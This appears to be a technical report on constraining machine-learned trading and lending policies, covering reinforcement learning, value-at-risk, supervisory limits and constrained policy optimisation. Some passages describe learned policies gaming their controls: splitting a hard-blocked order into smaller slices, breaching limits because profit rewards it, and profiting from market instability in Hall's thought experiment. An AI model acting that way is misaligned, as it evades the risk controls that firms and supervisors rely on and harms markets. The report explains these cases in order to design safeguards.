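# Formal constraints on machine-learned trading and credit decisions

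## Learned trading and credit systems, and where a limit can be imposed

Banks, investment funds and lenders use statistical models to help decide what to buy, how fast to trade, whom to lend to and how much to lend. In a learned decision system, a computer fits the decision rule to data instead of a person writing it by hand. The fitted rule, called the *policy*, maps what the system observes to an action, such as an order or a loan decision.

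These decisions are also subject to limits. A fund caps the share of its money in any one company, a broker caps the size of an order, and a lender turns down loans whose repayments would take too much of an applicant's income. Some limits come from law and others from the firm's risk managers. A *hard limit* is a condition that every decision must satisfy, even when breaking it would be profitable. Formal constraints are methods for keeping a learned policy within its limits, with a guarantee precise enough for someone else to check.

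### Four kinds of decision

A portfolio policy takes as input recent prices and returns, the fund's present holdings, and perhaps company accounts and news. Its action is a set of weights, the fraction of the fund to hold in each asset. The reward is usually the change in the fund's value over the next day or month, minus trading costs.

Order execution begins after someone has decided to trade. Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 500,000 shares by the close, with the price at £20.00. Selling the whole block at once would push the price down, while waiting would expose the fund to changes in the market price. The policy takes as input the shares left, the time left and the queue of buy and sell offers, and outputs the size and price of the next slice of the order. If the slices sell for £19.96 on average, the shortfall is 4p a share, or £20,000. The reward is the negative of that shortfall.

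For loan approval, the observations are the details in the application, such as income, existing debts and repayment history. The action is to approve or reject the loan, sometimes with an interest rate. The policy often has two parts, a model that predicts the probability of default and a cut-off. If a loan earns the lender £900 when the borrower repays and costs £6,000 when the borrower defaults, lending breaks even at a default probability of 900/6,900, about 13%. The lender learns the outcome months or years later, and only for the applicants it accepted.

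A card issuer repeatedly reviews each customer's credit limit. It observes balances, spending and missed payments, then raises, holds or cuts the limit. The reward is interest and fees minus losses on default. The action changes what the issuer observes next, because a customer with a higher limit may run up a larger balance, which earns more interest for a while but costs the issuer more if the customer stops paying.

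Agents built on large language models make some of the same decisions from a wider range of inputs. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviews 185 studies of such systems and their background. The trading agents it covers read text, numbers and charts, keep a memory of earlier episodes, and output orders, position changes or portfolio weights.

### How far firms use them

The most detailed recent figures for Britain come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey run with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published on 26 October. Of the 196 firms that responded, 86% used AI. Only 105 completed the full questionnaire, which included the detailed questions about AI agents. Of these, 80% had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

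DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 46% of the full respondents had agents that execute actions within predefined rules, 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions, and 2% had agents with broad autonomy. The categories overlap. No more than 9% expected agents to execute trades, initiate payments or approve customer outcomes, even counting deployments planned for the coming year.

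The results describe the participating firms, not the whole sector, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The rise from 75% in 2024 needs careful interpretation because both the respondents and the scope of the questions changed. Counting firms also hides differences in how many AI systems they have. Ten respondents accounted for 43% of all the AI systems in the survey, according to Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

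Large trading houses appear equally cautious. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades on its own, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese summary of Financial Times reporting. However, the Dutch markets regulator surveyed firms that trade with their own money and found machine learning in wide use, mostly in simpler forms (linear and logistic regression). Jonathan Hall cited that survey in *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), a speech on deep learning and financial stability. He was then an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for risks to the financial system as a whole, but he spoke for himself.

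### How a policy learns from reward

Supervised learning fits a model that predicts default by comparing its predictions with known outcomes and reducing the error. *Reinforcement learning* fits the policy itself by trying actions and scoring the results. The *state* is the information the system has when it decides, the *action* is what it does, and the *reward* is a number that scores the result.

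Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes the usual model of such a problem as two objects. One is P(s′ | s, a), the probability of each next state s′ after action a in state s. The other is r(s, a), the reward. The aim is a policy π that maximises the expected total

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ],

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

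Q-learning, one common algorithm, shows how the search proceeds. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that follows from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. After every step it corrects that estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ].

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. The bracketed term is the difference between the new estimate from the latest step and the previous estimate, and η is a small step size. For the card issuer, one step might consist of an account with a £2,000 limit, a decision to raise it, a month's interest less losses, and the account a month later. Over many steps, the estimates improve and the policy shifts towards the actions with the highest Q.

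The algorithm needs only samples of experience, which makes it useful when nobody can write down P for a market or a population of borrowers. But it offers weaker assurance. Rawat warns that reinforcement learning can settle on an inferior policy without any diagnostic sign.

### Why profit alone leaves the limits out

Q-learning updates its estimates using a reward, a discount factor and earlier estimates. A limit affects the learned policy only if it appears in the reward, makes an action unavailable or changes what follows from an action.

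Training a policy on profit alone pushes it to break limits, not just ignore them, because limits usually reduce profit. Suppose a portfolio policy can hold one share with an expected return of 6% a year or another with 5%, and can borrow at 4%. Each pound moved from the second share to the first adds a penny a year to expected profit, and each pound borrowed and put into the first adds two pence. The policy with the highest expected profit therefore holds only the first share and borrows as much as anyone will lend. A rule that no holding may exceed half the fund would forbid this, but training on profit alone still leads to it.

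A policy trained on profit can still risk disaster, because training counts losses only on average. A trade with a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing £10 million has an expected cost of £10,000, so an £11,000 gain the rest of the time makes it worth taking by that measure. The data may not even show the risk, since a record of 500 independent trades of this kind has about a 61% chance of not including the big loss.

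A firm can subtract a *penalty* from the reward whenever the policy breaks a limit. This discourages breaches but doesn't prevent them, and the most profitable applicants are the most likely to be approved despite the limit. For example, the lender in the earlier example, whose loan earns £900 or loses £6,000, might have a rule that repayments may not exceed 40% of income. An applicant over that limit with a 10% default probability is worth £210 in expected profit, so a profit-only policy approves the loan. A £300 penalty turns this into a loss of £90, and the policy refuses. But an applicant over the same limit with a 2% default probability is worth £762, which leaves £462 after the penalty, so the policy still approves the loan.

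Omissions from the reward work the same way. Training in a simulator without transaction costs gives a policy no incentive to trade less. Xia and colleagues counted 80 systems tested in a closed loop, where the agent's actions feed into a backtest, simulation or live market, and 47 of them reported explicit transaction costs.

Hall extended the argument beyond the firm's own losses. He argued that whatever measure the reward contains becomes the target, and that a trader's return is only a proxy for what the public needs from a market. He imagined a deep-learning trader that models other traders' behaviour and learns that unstable markets are the most profitable. Such a system would profit from amplifying a shock, and this tendency might not show on a normal day. This was a thought experiment, and Hall said he saw nothing of the kind in the market in 2024. He also noted that trading firms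 share many of these worries for commercial reasons. The worry is strongest where the harm falls on others, because a firm's interest in its own survival doesn't cover that.

### Measuring the worst losses

Since an average can hide a rare disaster, risk managers measure the tail of the loss distribution, its worst few per cent. *Value-at-risk* (VaR) is the loss that results exceed with only a stated small probability over a stated period. *Expected shortfall*, also known as conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), is the average loss in the worst stated share of cases. In symbols, for a loss L and a probability α,

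VaR(α) = the smallest x for which P(L > x) ≤ α,

and expected shortfall is the average of VaR(u) over all u between 0 and α.

Suppose two trading desks each face 100 equally likely results for tomorrow. The table ranks their losses, in thousands of pounds.

| Rank of loss | Desk A | Desk B |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 60 | 400 |
| 2nd | 55 | 150 |
| 3rd | 50 | 60 |
| 4th | 45 | 50 |
| 5th | 40 | 40 |
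| 6th | 35 | 35 |
| The other 94 | 35 or less | 35 or less |
| **One-day VaR at 5%** | **35** | **35** |
| **Expected shortfall at 5%** | **50** | **140** |

At each desk, five results in a hundred are losses of more than £35,000, so both have a 5% VaR of £35,000. Expected shortfall is the average of those five losses, which is £50,000 for desk A (£250,000 divided by five) and £140,000 for desk B (£700,000 divided by five). A policy constrained only by a VaR limit could move from A's position to B's without changing the VaR its managers monitor.

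Both measures depend on an estimate of the distribution, and that estimate can be poor for the large losses they are meant to capture. Hall's example was Long-Term Capital Management, the hedge fund that almost collapsed in 1998. Its VaR calculations left out data from earlier periods of high volatility, such as 1987. Estimates are also slow to check. If a 1% one-day VaR is right, a year of 250 trading days should have two or three losses beyond it, which is too few to tell a good estimate from a mediocre one with much confidence.

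### What a limit binds

Limits on a policy differ in what they apply to, and the difference decides how anyone could enforce them.

| The limit binds | Example | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| One decision | No order above 10,000 shares | g(s, a) ≤ 0 at every step |
| An average over time | Trading averages at most 5% of market volume | E[average of c(s, a)] ≤ d |
| The tail of losses | One-day expected shortfall at most £100,000 | ES(α) ≤ k |
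| A total over many decisions | Lending to one industry at most £50 million | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ B |

Here g measures how far a decision goes past its limit, c is the quantity being averaged, x is the amount each decision adds, and d, k and B are the ceilings.

A limit on one decision is the easiest to check because it requires only the state and the proposed action. But it may not prevent a large position from building up over many decisions. Under a cap of 10,000 shares per order, for example, a policy can still buy two million shares in a day by sending 200 orders.

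A limit on average trading volume can allow very heavy trading on a single day. If volume is steady, a system that trades nothing for nine days and half the market's volume on the tenth averages 5% of market volume. The constrained Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model for learning under limits, nonetheless handles a limit most naturally when it is a ceiling on an expected cost, which is a kind of average.

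A single order or loan can't show whether a policy meets a tail limit, because the limit concerns losses that mostly haven't happened. Someone first has to model the distribution of losses, and the guarantee depends on how accurate that model is.

A limit on a total is stricter than a limit on an average, because it must hold in what actually happens and not only in expectation. If the system keeps a running sum, it can enforce a limit on total orders or lending by checking each decision, for example by approving a loan only if the sum including that loan stays under the ceiling. Refusing new orders does not guarantee that total trading losses stay under a cap, because the assets the fund already owns can still fall in price.

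### Where a limit can go

A firm can build the limit into the training objective, either as a penalty or as a cap on some expected cost. It can restrict the policy's possible actions to exclude forbidden orders or loans. It can add a check outside the model that blocks or changes any decision that breaks the limit before it reaches the market or the customer. It can try to prove mathematically that no input within a stated range will make the fitted model breach the limit. It can also set rules for gathering new data, such as a cap on what a lender may lose on loans it grants to learn who repays.

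Limits can be imposed in more than one of these places at once. Hall wanted trading algorithms to have built-in stop limits and outside human oversight, including a kill switch. He also described a more cautious arrangement, which he understood to be current practice in 2024, in which firms use deep learning to look for trading signals and then act on them through older, more predictable algorithms.

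Where a firm can impose a limit depends partly on whether it built the model. In the 2026 survey, 77% of respondents relied on deep technical understanding of the AI systems they had built themselves, but only 24% did so for systems from outside suppliers, Lewis Silkin reports. A lender that buys its model can seldom rewrite the training objective and may lack the access needed for a proof. It can still decide which actions the model's output may trigger, and check each one. Staff may not be able to keep doing all of that checking. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that having a human in the loop for every agent action is unlikely to be realistic, CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI* reported. The measures the Bank was considering included circuit breakers that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if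 faulty AI models caused a meltdown.

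## The risk limits that supervisors set

Financial supervisors limit single orders, the positions of trading desks and funds, and the make-up of a bank's loan book. Before software can enforce any of these limits, someone has to write it as an inequality between a quantity the software can compute and a number that quantity must not pass. Some rules set the number, while others require the firm to set its own.

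### Limits on each order

In the United States, a broker that sends orders to an exchange must comply with Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), known as the market access rule. It covers the broker's own orders and those of customers who trade through its connection. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the broker needs controls "reasonably designed" to reject any order that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a pre-set credit or capital threshold. For one customer, a program could check

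E + p × q ≤ C,

where E is the exposure the customer already has, including orders sent but not yet filled, p and q are the price and quantity of the new order, and C is the threshold. Suppose C is $10 million and E is $9.4 million. An order for 20,000 shares at $40 would bring the total to $10.2 million, so the broker must reject it. An order for 10,000 would pass. The broker runs the same sum on its own total, and where appropriate sets narrower thresholds by sector or security.

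To prevent mistakes, the rule also requires the broker to reject orders that look like duplicates or fall outside appropriate price or size parameters, whether one at a time or over a short period. The price and size checks need a current reference price and two or three numbers from the broker, while the duplicate check needs a log of recent orders. Other parts of the rule are yes-or-no tests against a list, such as whether a customer may trade a particular security.

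These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control". A hedge fund that trades through a broker can build any limits it likes into its learned policy, but the broker must still run its own. The broker may assign some regulatory checks by written contract to a customer that is itself a registered broker or dealer, but not the credit, capital, price and size checks. In 2014, SEC staff said that the customer must also be better placed than the broker to run the check and must not be trading for its own account, as the National Law Review reported. The staff accepted independent third-party tools, so the broker does not have to write the software itself. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply.

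In June 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 611, a different trading rule that is mentioned in the market access rule (Rule 15c3-5). The proposal includes conforming amendments to the market access rule, according to Morrison Foerster (2026).

The European Union's counterpart is Article 15 of RTS 6, a technical standard under MiFID II, the EU's main law on securities trading. The article, in a chapter called *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires five automatic controls.

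| Control | A check that software could run | Data it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Price collar | L ≤ p ≤ U | Reference price for the instrument, order price |
| Maximum order value | p × q ≤ V | Price, quantity, currency |
| Maximum order volume | q ≤ Q | Quantity |
| Message limit | m ≤ M | Count of orders, changes and cancellations in a recent period |
| Execution throttle | r ≤ R | Count of times the strategy has run since the last reset |

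The collar must also apply over a period of time, so that a series of small steps can't move the price far. Unlike the other controls, the throttle switches the trading system off once the strategy has repeated itself the set number of times, and the system stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

The firm chooses L, U, V, Q, M and R. Article 15 also requires market and credit risk limits that reflect the firm's capital, clearing arrangements, strategy, risk tolerance and experience, including how long it has traded by algorithm and how much it relies on outside suppliers. The firm must adjust these limits as prices and liquidity change. It must also block orders that threaten its own risk thresholds, with controls where appropriate on exposure to a client, an instrument, a trader, a desk or the whole firm. Translating the simpler checks into code is now routine. The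 FIX Trading Community, which maintains the message format that much of the industry uses for orders, has standard codes for the price and value checks, with Article 15 cited in their definitions.

These rules still apply when a person approves the order. In the EU, trading counts as algorithmic if a computer determines any parameter of the order, such as its timing, price or size. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) makes explicit that this is so even when a trader authorises the order before it goes out. A language-model agent that proposes "sell 5,000 at £19.95" and waits for a trader to approve it is therefore trading algorithmically. An agent that only points out an opportunity is not, provided that the execution isn't algorithmic either.

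### Hard blocks, soft blocks and sliced orders

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, issued the briefing on 26 February 2026. The briefing followed a review of firms' pre-trade controls that ESMA and national supervisors carried out after a 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. Most firms had such controls, but the way they set and governed them varied a good deal and wasn't always robust.

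The briefing sorts the controls into two kinds. A *hard block* stops an order, and the trader can't override it. A *soft block* has a lower threshold and warns the trader, who may still proceed. Hard blocks are mandatory because Article 15 already requires firms to block or cancel such orders. Soft blocks are optional, though ESMA strongly recommends them. With a hard block at 50,000 shares and a soft block at 40,000, an order for 45,000 triggers a warning and an order for 55,000 is stopped. ESMA wants traders to take a deliberate step to get past the warning, such as re-entering the order.

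Soft blocks work poorly for a policy that trades without a person. The alert is meant to make a trader stop and think, but it only delays a program that resubmits automatically. The briefing partly covers this case, because under it alerts also go to the staff who monitor trading in real time, and repeated alerts are a reason to look for unusual activity. The hard block still provides most of the protection.

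Article 15 lets a firm submit an order that a hard block has stopped, but only for a specific trade, temporarily and in exceptional circumstances. The risk management function must verify the exception and a designated individual must authorise it. ESMA forbids traders to override a hard block without a thorough prior review of its parameters, even with someone else's consent. In this report's terms, a hard block is a hard limit for the policy and the trader, but the firm can bypass it in exceptional cases.

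Traders also may not evade the block by splitting a refused order into smaller ones. A reinforcement learning policy rewarded for completing a sale can discover this tactic by trial and error. If an order for 55,000 shares earns no reward and two orders for 27,500 go through, training will favour the two orders. Checking each order's size isn't enough to distinguish evasion from ordinary execution, because traders also split large orders in ordinary execution.

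ESMA's answer is to apply the limit to the whole as well as the parts. The order that the firm sets out to trade is the *parent order*, and the slices that reach the market are its *child orders*. The briefing expects firms to check all of the following:

parent quantity ≤ Q₁

each child quantity ≤ Q₂

running total of child quantities ≤ parent quantity

Suppose an algorithm has a parent order to sell 200,000 shares in slices of 10,000, and a fault stops it from registering its own sales, so it keeps selling. The parent order passed its check at the start, and every slice passes the check on child orders. A third check, on the running total of the slices, blocks the 21st slice. ESMA gives this kind of loop as the reason for requiring the third check, and says that checks on child orders alone do not meet supervisory expectations. To run the third check, the software must match every slice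 to its parent. It also needs a rule for slices that the algorithm cancels and sends again at a new price, because counting cancelled slices towards the total may stop a normal sale halfway.

ESMA doesn't supply values for Q₁ and Q₂ either. It expects each firm to have a documented method for choosing them, backed by quantitative data. The method must account for the type of trading, the instruments and venues, price levels, liquidity, volatility and the firm's risk tolerance. It must also cover the full range of signals that the trading system may act on, and whether the technology behind them is deterministic. ESMA names reinforcement learning, deep learning, neural networks and generative AI as sources of such signals, which often lead to orders without human intervention.

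Setting an order cap slightly above last year's largest order works if next year's orders come from the same process. But a learned policy can encounter market conditions unlike its training data and generate orders unlike any it has generated before, so the firm has to consider the orders the policy could generate as well as its past orders. Firms should also count how often each control triggers and use the counts when they review it, though the count alone can't show whether a cap that has never blocked an order is well placed or far too high.

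A firm that uses an outside supplier's trading algorithm remains fully responsible for the controls, and ESMA expects it to take an active part in calibrating them. Unlike Article 15, which is law, ESMA's briefing isn't binding, and firms don't have to explain departures from it. CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a law firm's summary, still advises firms to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

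### Limits on desks and funds

A desk can respect every order limit and still build up a position that could ruin it. Banks therefore cap the value-at-risk or expected shortfall of each trading desk. If x stands for the desk's positions, the limit is

ES(x) ≤ k.

To compute the left-hand side, software needs all the desk's positions, a history of the prices and rates that affect their value, and a model that calculates that value from the prices and rates.

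The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes common standards for bank supervisors, revised its market-risk standard in 2019. The standard binds a bank only once the bank's country has put it into law, and countries have moved at different speeds. A bank that uses its own models must hold capital in proportion to expected shortfall, measured over the worst 2.5% of cases, so the capital charge works like a penalty. The bank must also set trading limits for each desk. The standard contains no general ceiling on a desk's expected shortfall, so the bank chooses the hard limit k itself.

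The standard does specify a test of the model. *Backtesting* here means comparing each day's loss with the VaR the bank had estimated for that day, and counting the exceptions, the days when the loss was larger. For the bank as a whole, with a 1% one-day VaR, up to four exceptions in a year have no consequences. With five or more, the bank must hold more capital, because the multiplier on its expected shortfall rises from 1.5 at four exceptions to 2 at ten. A desk that has more than 12 exceptions at the 1% level in a year, or more than 30 at the 2.5% level, loses permission to use the bank's own model for its capital and must use a standard formula instead.

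If the 1% VaR is correct and the days are independent, the chance of five or more exceptions in 250 days is about 11%. If losses exceed the VaR on 2% of days, twice as often as they should, the bank still has a 44% chance of recording four or fewer exceptions. The desk threshold is looser. A desk whose losses exceed its 1% VaR on 4% of days has roughly an 80% chance of recording no more than 12 exceptions, although it might fail the test at the 2.5% level. Passing the backtest is therefore weak evidence that ES(x) is right.

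Checking a risk limit before each order is harder than checking size, because the software has to work out the risk of the desk's positions with the new order added. Recomputing everything may take too long. Expected shortfall offers a shortcut, because the expected shortfall of two positions together is never more than the sum of the two taken separately. If Δ is the new order, it is enough to check

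ES(x) + ES(Δ) ≤ k.

This blocks some orders that would have been fine, such as a hedge that reduces the desk's risk, but it always keeps the modelled risk at or below k.

Adding up the VaRs of separate positions can understate their combined risk. Take two independent bonds, each with a 4% chance of losing £100 and otherwise no loss. The 5% VaR of each is zero, since losses occur less than 5% of the time. The chance that at least one defaults is 7.84%, so the 5% VaR of the pair is £100. A program that added the two VaRs would record no risk. The expected shortfall of each bond is £80, and that of the pair is about £103, which is below the sum of £160.

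Investment funds are the main place where a supervisor puts a number directly on VaR. The SEC's Rule 18f-4, adopted in 2020, covers American mutual funds and similar funds that use derivatives beyond a small amount. The usual test compares the fund with a reference portfolio, such as a market index:

VaR(fund) ≤ 2 × VaR(reference portfolio).

If no reference portfolio is suitable, the fund's VaR may not exceed 20% of its net assets. Funds must measure VaR over 20 trading days at a 99% confidence level, using at least three years of market data, and check compliance every business day. A fund that exceeds the limit must get back under it promptly. If that takes more than five business days, the derivatives risk manager must report to the board.

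European retail funds that follow the EU's UCITS rules face much the same limits. Under 2010 guidelines from European securities regulators, a UCITS fund that uses the VaR method must keep its VaR to no more than twice that of a reference portfolio or 20% of its net assets, again over 20 business days at the 1% level. The fund must normally use at least one year of data, rather than three. Funds with simpler derivatives can add up their exposures instead of using VaR.

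The fund itself estimates the VaR that is compared with the 20% limit. Suppose its daily returns are independent and normally distributed around zero. Its 20-day VaR at 1% is then 2.33 × √20, or about 10.4, times the standard deviation of a day's return. If the fund estimates that standard deviation at 1.8%, the VaR is 18.7% of net assets and the fund complies. If it estimates 2%, the VaR is 20.8% and the same portfolio is in breach. Including one bad month in the data could raise the estimate enough to put the fund over the limit.

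Under the relative test, the fund's limit can rise in a crisis. If the reference portfolio's VaR rises from 8% to 15%, the fund's ceiling rises from 16% to 30%. A policy trained to use all the risk it is allowed could then keep its positions and remain compliant, whereas the absolute cap would have forced it to sell. That may be better for the market than a forced sale, but investors bear more risk than a reader of the 20% figure might expect.

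### Limits on lending

The Basel Committee's large-exposures standard, which dates from 2014, limits what a bank may have at stake with one borrower or trading partner:

total exposure to the counterparty ≤ 25% of Tier 1 capital.

Tier 1 capital is the part of a bank's funding that can absorb losses while the bank keeps operating, mostly shareholders' money and retained profits. A stricter limit of 15% applies to exposures between the world's most systemically important banks. A group of connected companies counts as one counterparty, so the software needs a map of which companies control or depend on which others, and data on the bank's loans, undrawn credit lines and trades with all of them.

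For a bank with £2 billion of Tier 1 capital, the ceiling is £500 million. No mortgage is that large, so the limit matters for lending to companies and for trading between banks. If a large loss elsewhere reduces the bank's Tier 1 capital to £1.9 billion, the ceiling falls to £475 million, and an existing exposure of £480 million that previously complied is now over the limit. Checks on new loans cannot prevent such a breach, although keeping a margin below the ceiling would help.

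National versions of the rule have their own exceptions. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, used to let excess exposures in the trading book reach 500%. It has replaced this allowance with a limit of 85% of Tier 1 capital on third-party exposures, according to *PRA scraps trading book excess allowance and caps third-party exposures* (Wraight, 2026).

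British mortgage lending has a different sort of limit, on the mix of loans. A loan counts as high loan-to-income if it is at least 4.5 times the borrower's annual income, for example £180,000 or more on an income of £40,000. Until recently, as the PRA described the rule, each sizeable lender had to keep such loans to no more than 15% of the number of new mortgages it made in a year. Landlord Knowledge's *FCA and PRA scrap 15% high-LTI cap from 28 October* (2026) reported that this firm-level cap ended on 28 October 2026. The 15% limit now applies to the market as a whole.

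The old rule still shows how a limit on a mix works, and a lender may keep a similar internal limit. If H is the number of high loan-to-income mortgages and N the number of all new mortgages, the condition is H ≤ 0.15 × N. A high loan-to-income mortgage cannot satisfy it alone, because its share would be 100%. Suppose a lender has made 400 mortgages, 58 of them high loan-to-income, and more applicants for high loan-to-income mortgages arrive one after another.

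| Event | High loans | All loans | Share | Within 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 58 | 400 | 14.5% | Yes |
| One more high loan | 59 | 401 | 14.7% | Yes |
| Another | 60 | 402 | 14.9% | Yes |
| A third | 61 | 403 | 15.1% | No |

The lender has to refuse the third applicant or make that person wait, even if all three applications are identical. A credit model can't make this distinction from the application alone. It also needs the two running counts, which are easiest to supply as a single balance, 0.15 × N − H. Each ordinary loan adds 0.15 to the balance and each high loan subtracts 0.85. The lender starts with a balance of 2 and has 0.3 left after two high loans. Four ordinary loans raise it to 0.9, enough for one more high loan, which brings the total to 61 high loans in 407, or just under 15%.

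A lender can also exceed the limit without making any new loans. If the counts cover the last four quarters, the oldest loans drop out as each quarter ends. Suppose the lender stops at 60 high loans in 402, a share of 14.9%, and the oldest quarter had 100 loans, of which only 10 were high. When those drop out, the lender has 50 high loans in 302, a share of 16.6%. To avoid this, a lender has to look ahead to which loans will drop out and stay far enough below the limit to allow for them.

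Under the market-wide limit, H and N are sums over all lenders. One lender can therefore go well above 15% without breaching the limit, and its software can't check the limit because it doesn't have the other lenders' figures. The PRA and the FCA will calculate the market-wide figure every quarter and the PRA will publish it, according to the FCA's *The Financial Policy Committee's recommendation on loan to income ratios* (2026). The regulators will also monitor individual firms' shares, and the FCA's guidance allows for temporary extra guidance. A practical approach for a lender using a learned policy is to set an internal cap that staff can lower when the market-wide figure gets close to 15%.

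Lending wasn't very close to the limit in early 2026. High loans made up 13.2% of new mortgages in the first quarter, but the four-quarter average was 10.8%, according to Mortgage Solutions' *Mortgage repayments to rise just £45 over the next two years* (2026). The average responds slowly, so a lender watching only that figure would notice a surge late.

The definition of a high loan may change as well. That autumn, The Business Times' *Bank of England may raise high-risk mortgage threshold* reported that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee was examining whether to raise the threshold from 4.5 to 5 times income. Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026) pointed out that the Chancellor, in a letter on 28 October, asked the committee to consider how the framework could improve access to home ownership but did not announce a new limit. A lender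 would do well to store both the 4.5 multiple and the 15% limit as settings outside the model, since a policy that learned them in training would need retraining after every change.

### Numbers fixed by law and numbers the firm must choose

| Limit | Number in the rule | Who measures the quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Order limits, Rule 15c3-5 | None | Broker |
| Order limits, RTS 6 Article 15 | None | Trading firm |
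| Desk expected shortfall | None | Bank, with its own model |
| Fund VaR | 20% of net assets, or twice the reference portfolio | Fund, with its own model |
| Large exposures | 25% of Tier 1 capital | Bank, by prescribed methods |
| High loan-to-income mortgages | 15% of the market's new loans | Regulators, from all lenders' data |

When the law sets both a limit and the method for measuring it, as with large exposures, a supervisor can check the bank's compliance by redoing the calculation. A fund's value at risk (VaR) is harder to verify from outside because two competent risk managers could get different answers for the same portfolio.

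Firms choose the number for most trading limits themselves, so a proof of compliance may do little to protect the market. A firm could set its maximum order at ten million shares in a thinly traded company, enforce that limit without a single failure, and prove mathematically that no order will ever exceed it, and the market would still get no protection. The rules guard against this only indirectly, through words such as "appropriate" in Rule 15c3-5 and through the duty in RTS 6 to tie risk limits to the firm's capital and experience. To choose the maximum order size Q, the firm has to judge how much damage one order could do, and it must be able to defend that judgement to a supervisor separately from any evidence that the policy's orders stay below Q.

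## Training a policy under a limit on expected or extreme losses

A firm that uses a fixed penalty has to guess how large to make it, and a penalty large enough to prevent breaches may also eliminate most of the policy's profit. In constrained training, the firm specifies the loss limit and the algorithm calculates the size of the penalty during training.

### The constrained Markov decision process

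The standard model gives each step a cost c(s, a) as well as a reward. The cost can be anything the firm can compute at each step, such as the volume traded, or 1 on a day that breaks a rule and 0 on any other day. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define a *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) as the problem

maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d,

where C(π) = E[ c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + … ] is the expected total cost, discounted in the same way as the reward, and d is the budget. With few states and known transition probabilities, linear programming finds the best policy exactly. For a market or a population of borrowers, training can only approximate it.

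Most methods start from the *Lagrangian*, which turns the limit into a penalty of variable size:

J(π) − λ [ C(π) − d ], with λ ≥ 0.

The number λ is the *multiplier*. In training, we choose π to make this expression as large as possible, while an imagined opponent chooses λ to make it as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the budget, the opponent can push the expression towards minus infinity by raising λ without limit. The opponent can do no better than λ = 0 against a policy within the budget, which leaves J(π). The best choice of π is therefore the most profitable policy within the budget, which solves the original problem.

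In practice the algorithm alternates between improving the policy with λ held fixed and updating the multiplier:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η [ C(π) − d ] ).

The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds its loss limit and falls, but never below zero, while the policy is under it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the multiplier as a learned penalty for breaking the constraint.

Suppose a trading policy earns 20x − x² thousand pounds a day when its trading averages x% of market volume. Without a limit it settles at 10% and earns £100,000 a day. The firm wants an average of at most 5%. For a given λ the Lagrangian is largest at x = 10 − λ/2. If the policy moves to this x in every round, training goes as follows.

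| Round | λ (η = 1) | Share of volume | λ (η = 3) | Share of volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 1 | 5 | 7.5% | 15 | 2.5% |
| 2 | 7.5 | 6.3% | 7.5 | 6.3% |
| 3 | 8.8 | 5.6% | 11.3 | 4.4% |
| 4 | 9.4 | 5.3% | 9.4 | 5.3% |

With the small step size, the policy stays over the limit, but by less each round. With the large one, it moves back and forth across the limit. Both runs approach λ = 10, where the policy trades 5% of volume and earns £75,000 a day. At that multiplier, raising the limit slightly would add profit at a rate of £10,000 a day per percentage point.

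A neural network adjusts much more slowly than the policy in this example, and the delay makes the swings worse. The multiplier is in effect a running sum of past excesses, so after a long breach it stays high even when the policy is back within budget. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) adds one term that responds to the current excess and another that responds to its rate of change. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) adds a correction that acts only while the policy is over budget and is stronger where the cost responds weakly to changes in the policy's parameters. The swings do little harm in a simulator, provided nobody deploys a policy saved at the wrong moment. They matter much more if the policy learns from real trades or loans.

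### Constrained policy optimisation

A Lagrangian method promises compliance only once training has converged. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues proposed, aims to keep every intermediate policy close to the limit as well. At each update it

1. runs the current policy and records rewards and costs,
2. estimates how a small change in the parameters would alter both,
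3. chooses the change with the largest predicted gain in reward, among those that keep the predicted cost within d and the new policy's action probabilities close to the old ones, and
4. if no such change exists, takes a step that only reduces cost.

The algorithm still uses multipliers to solve step 3, but it computes them afresh each time, which avoids the lag of a running sum.

The predictions hold only near the current policy, and Achiam and colleagues proved how far the true cost can exceed the budget after one update:

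C(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γ ε / (1 − γ)².

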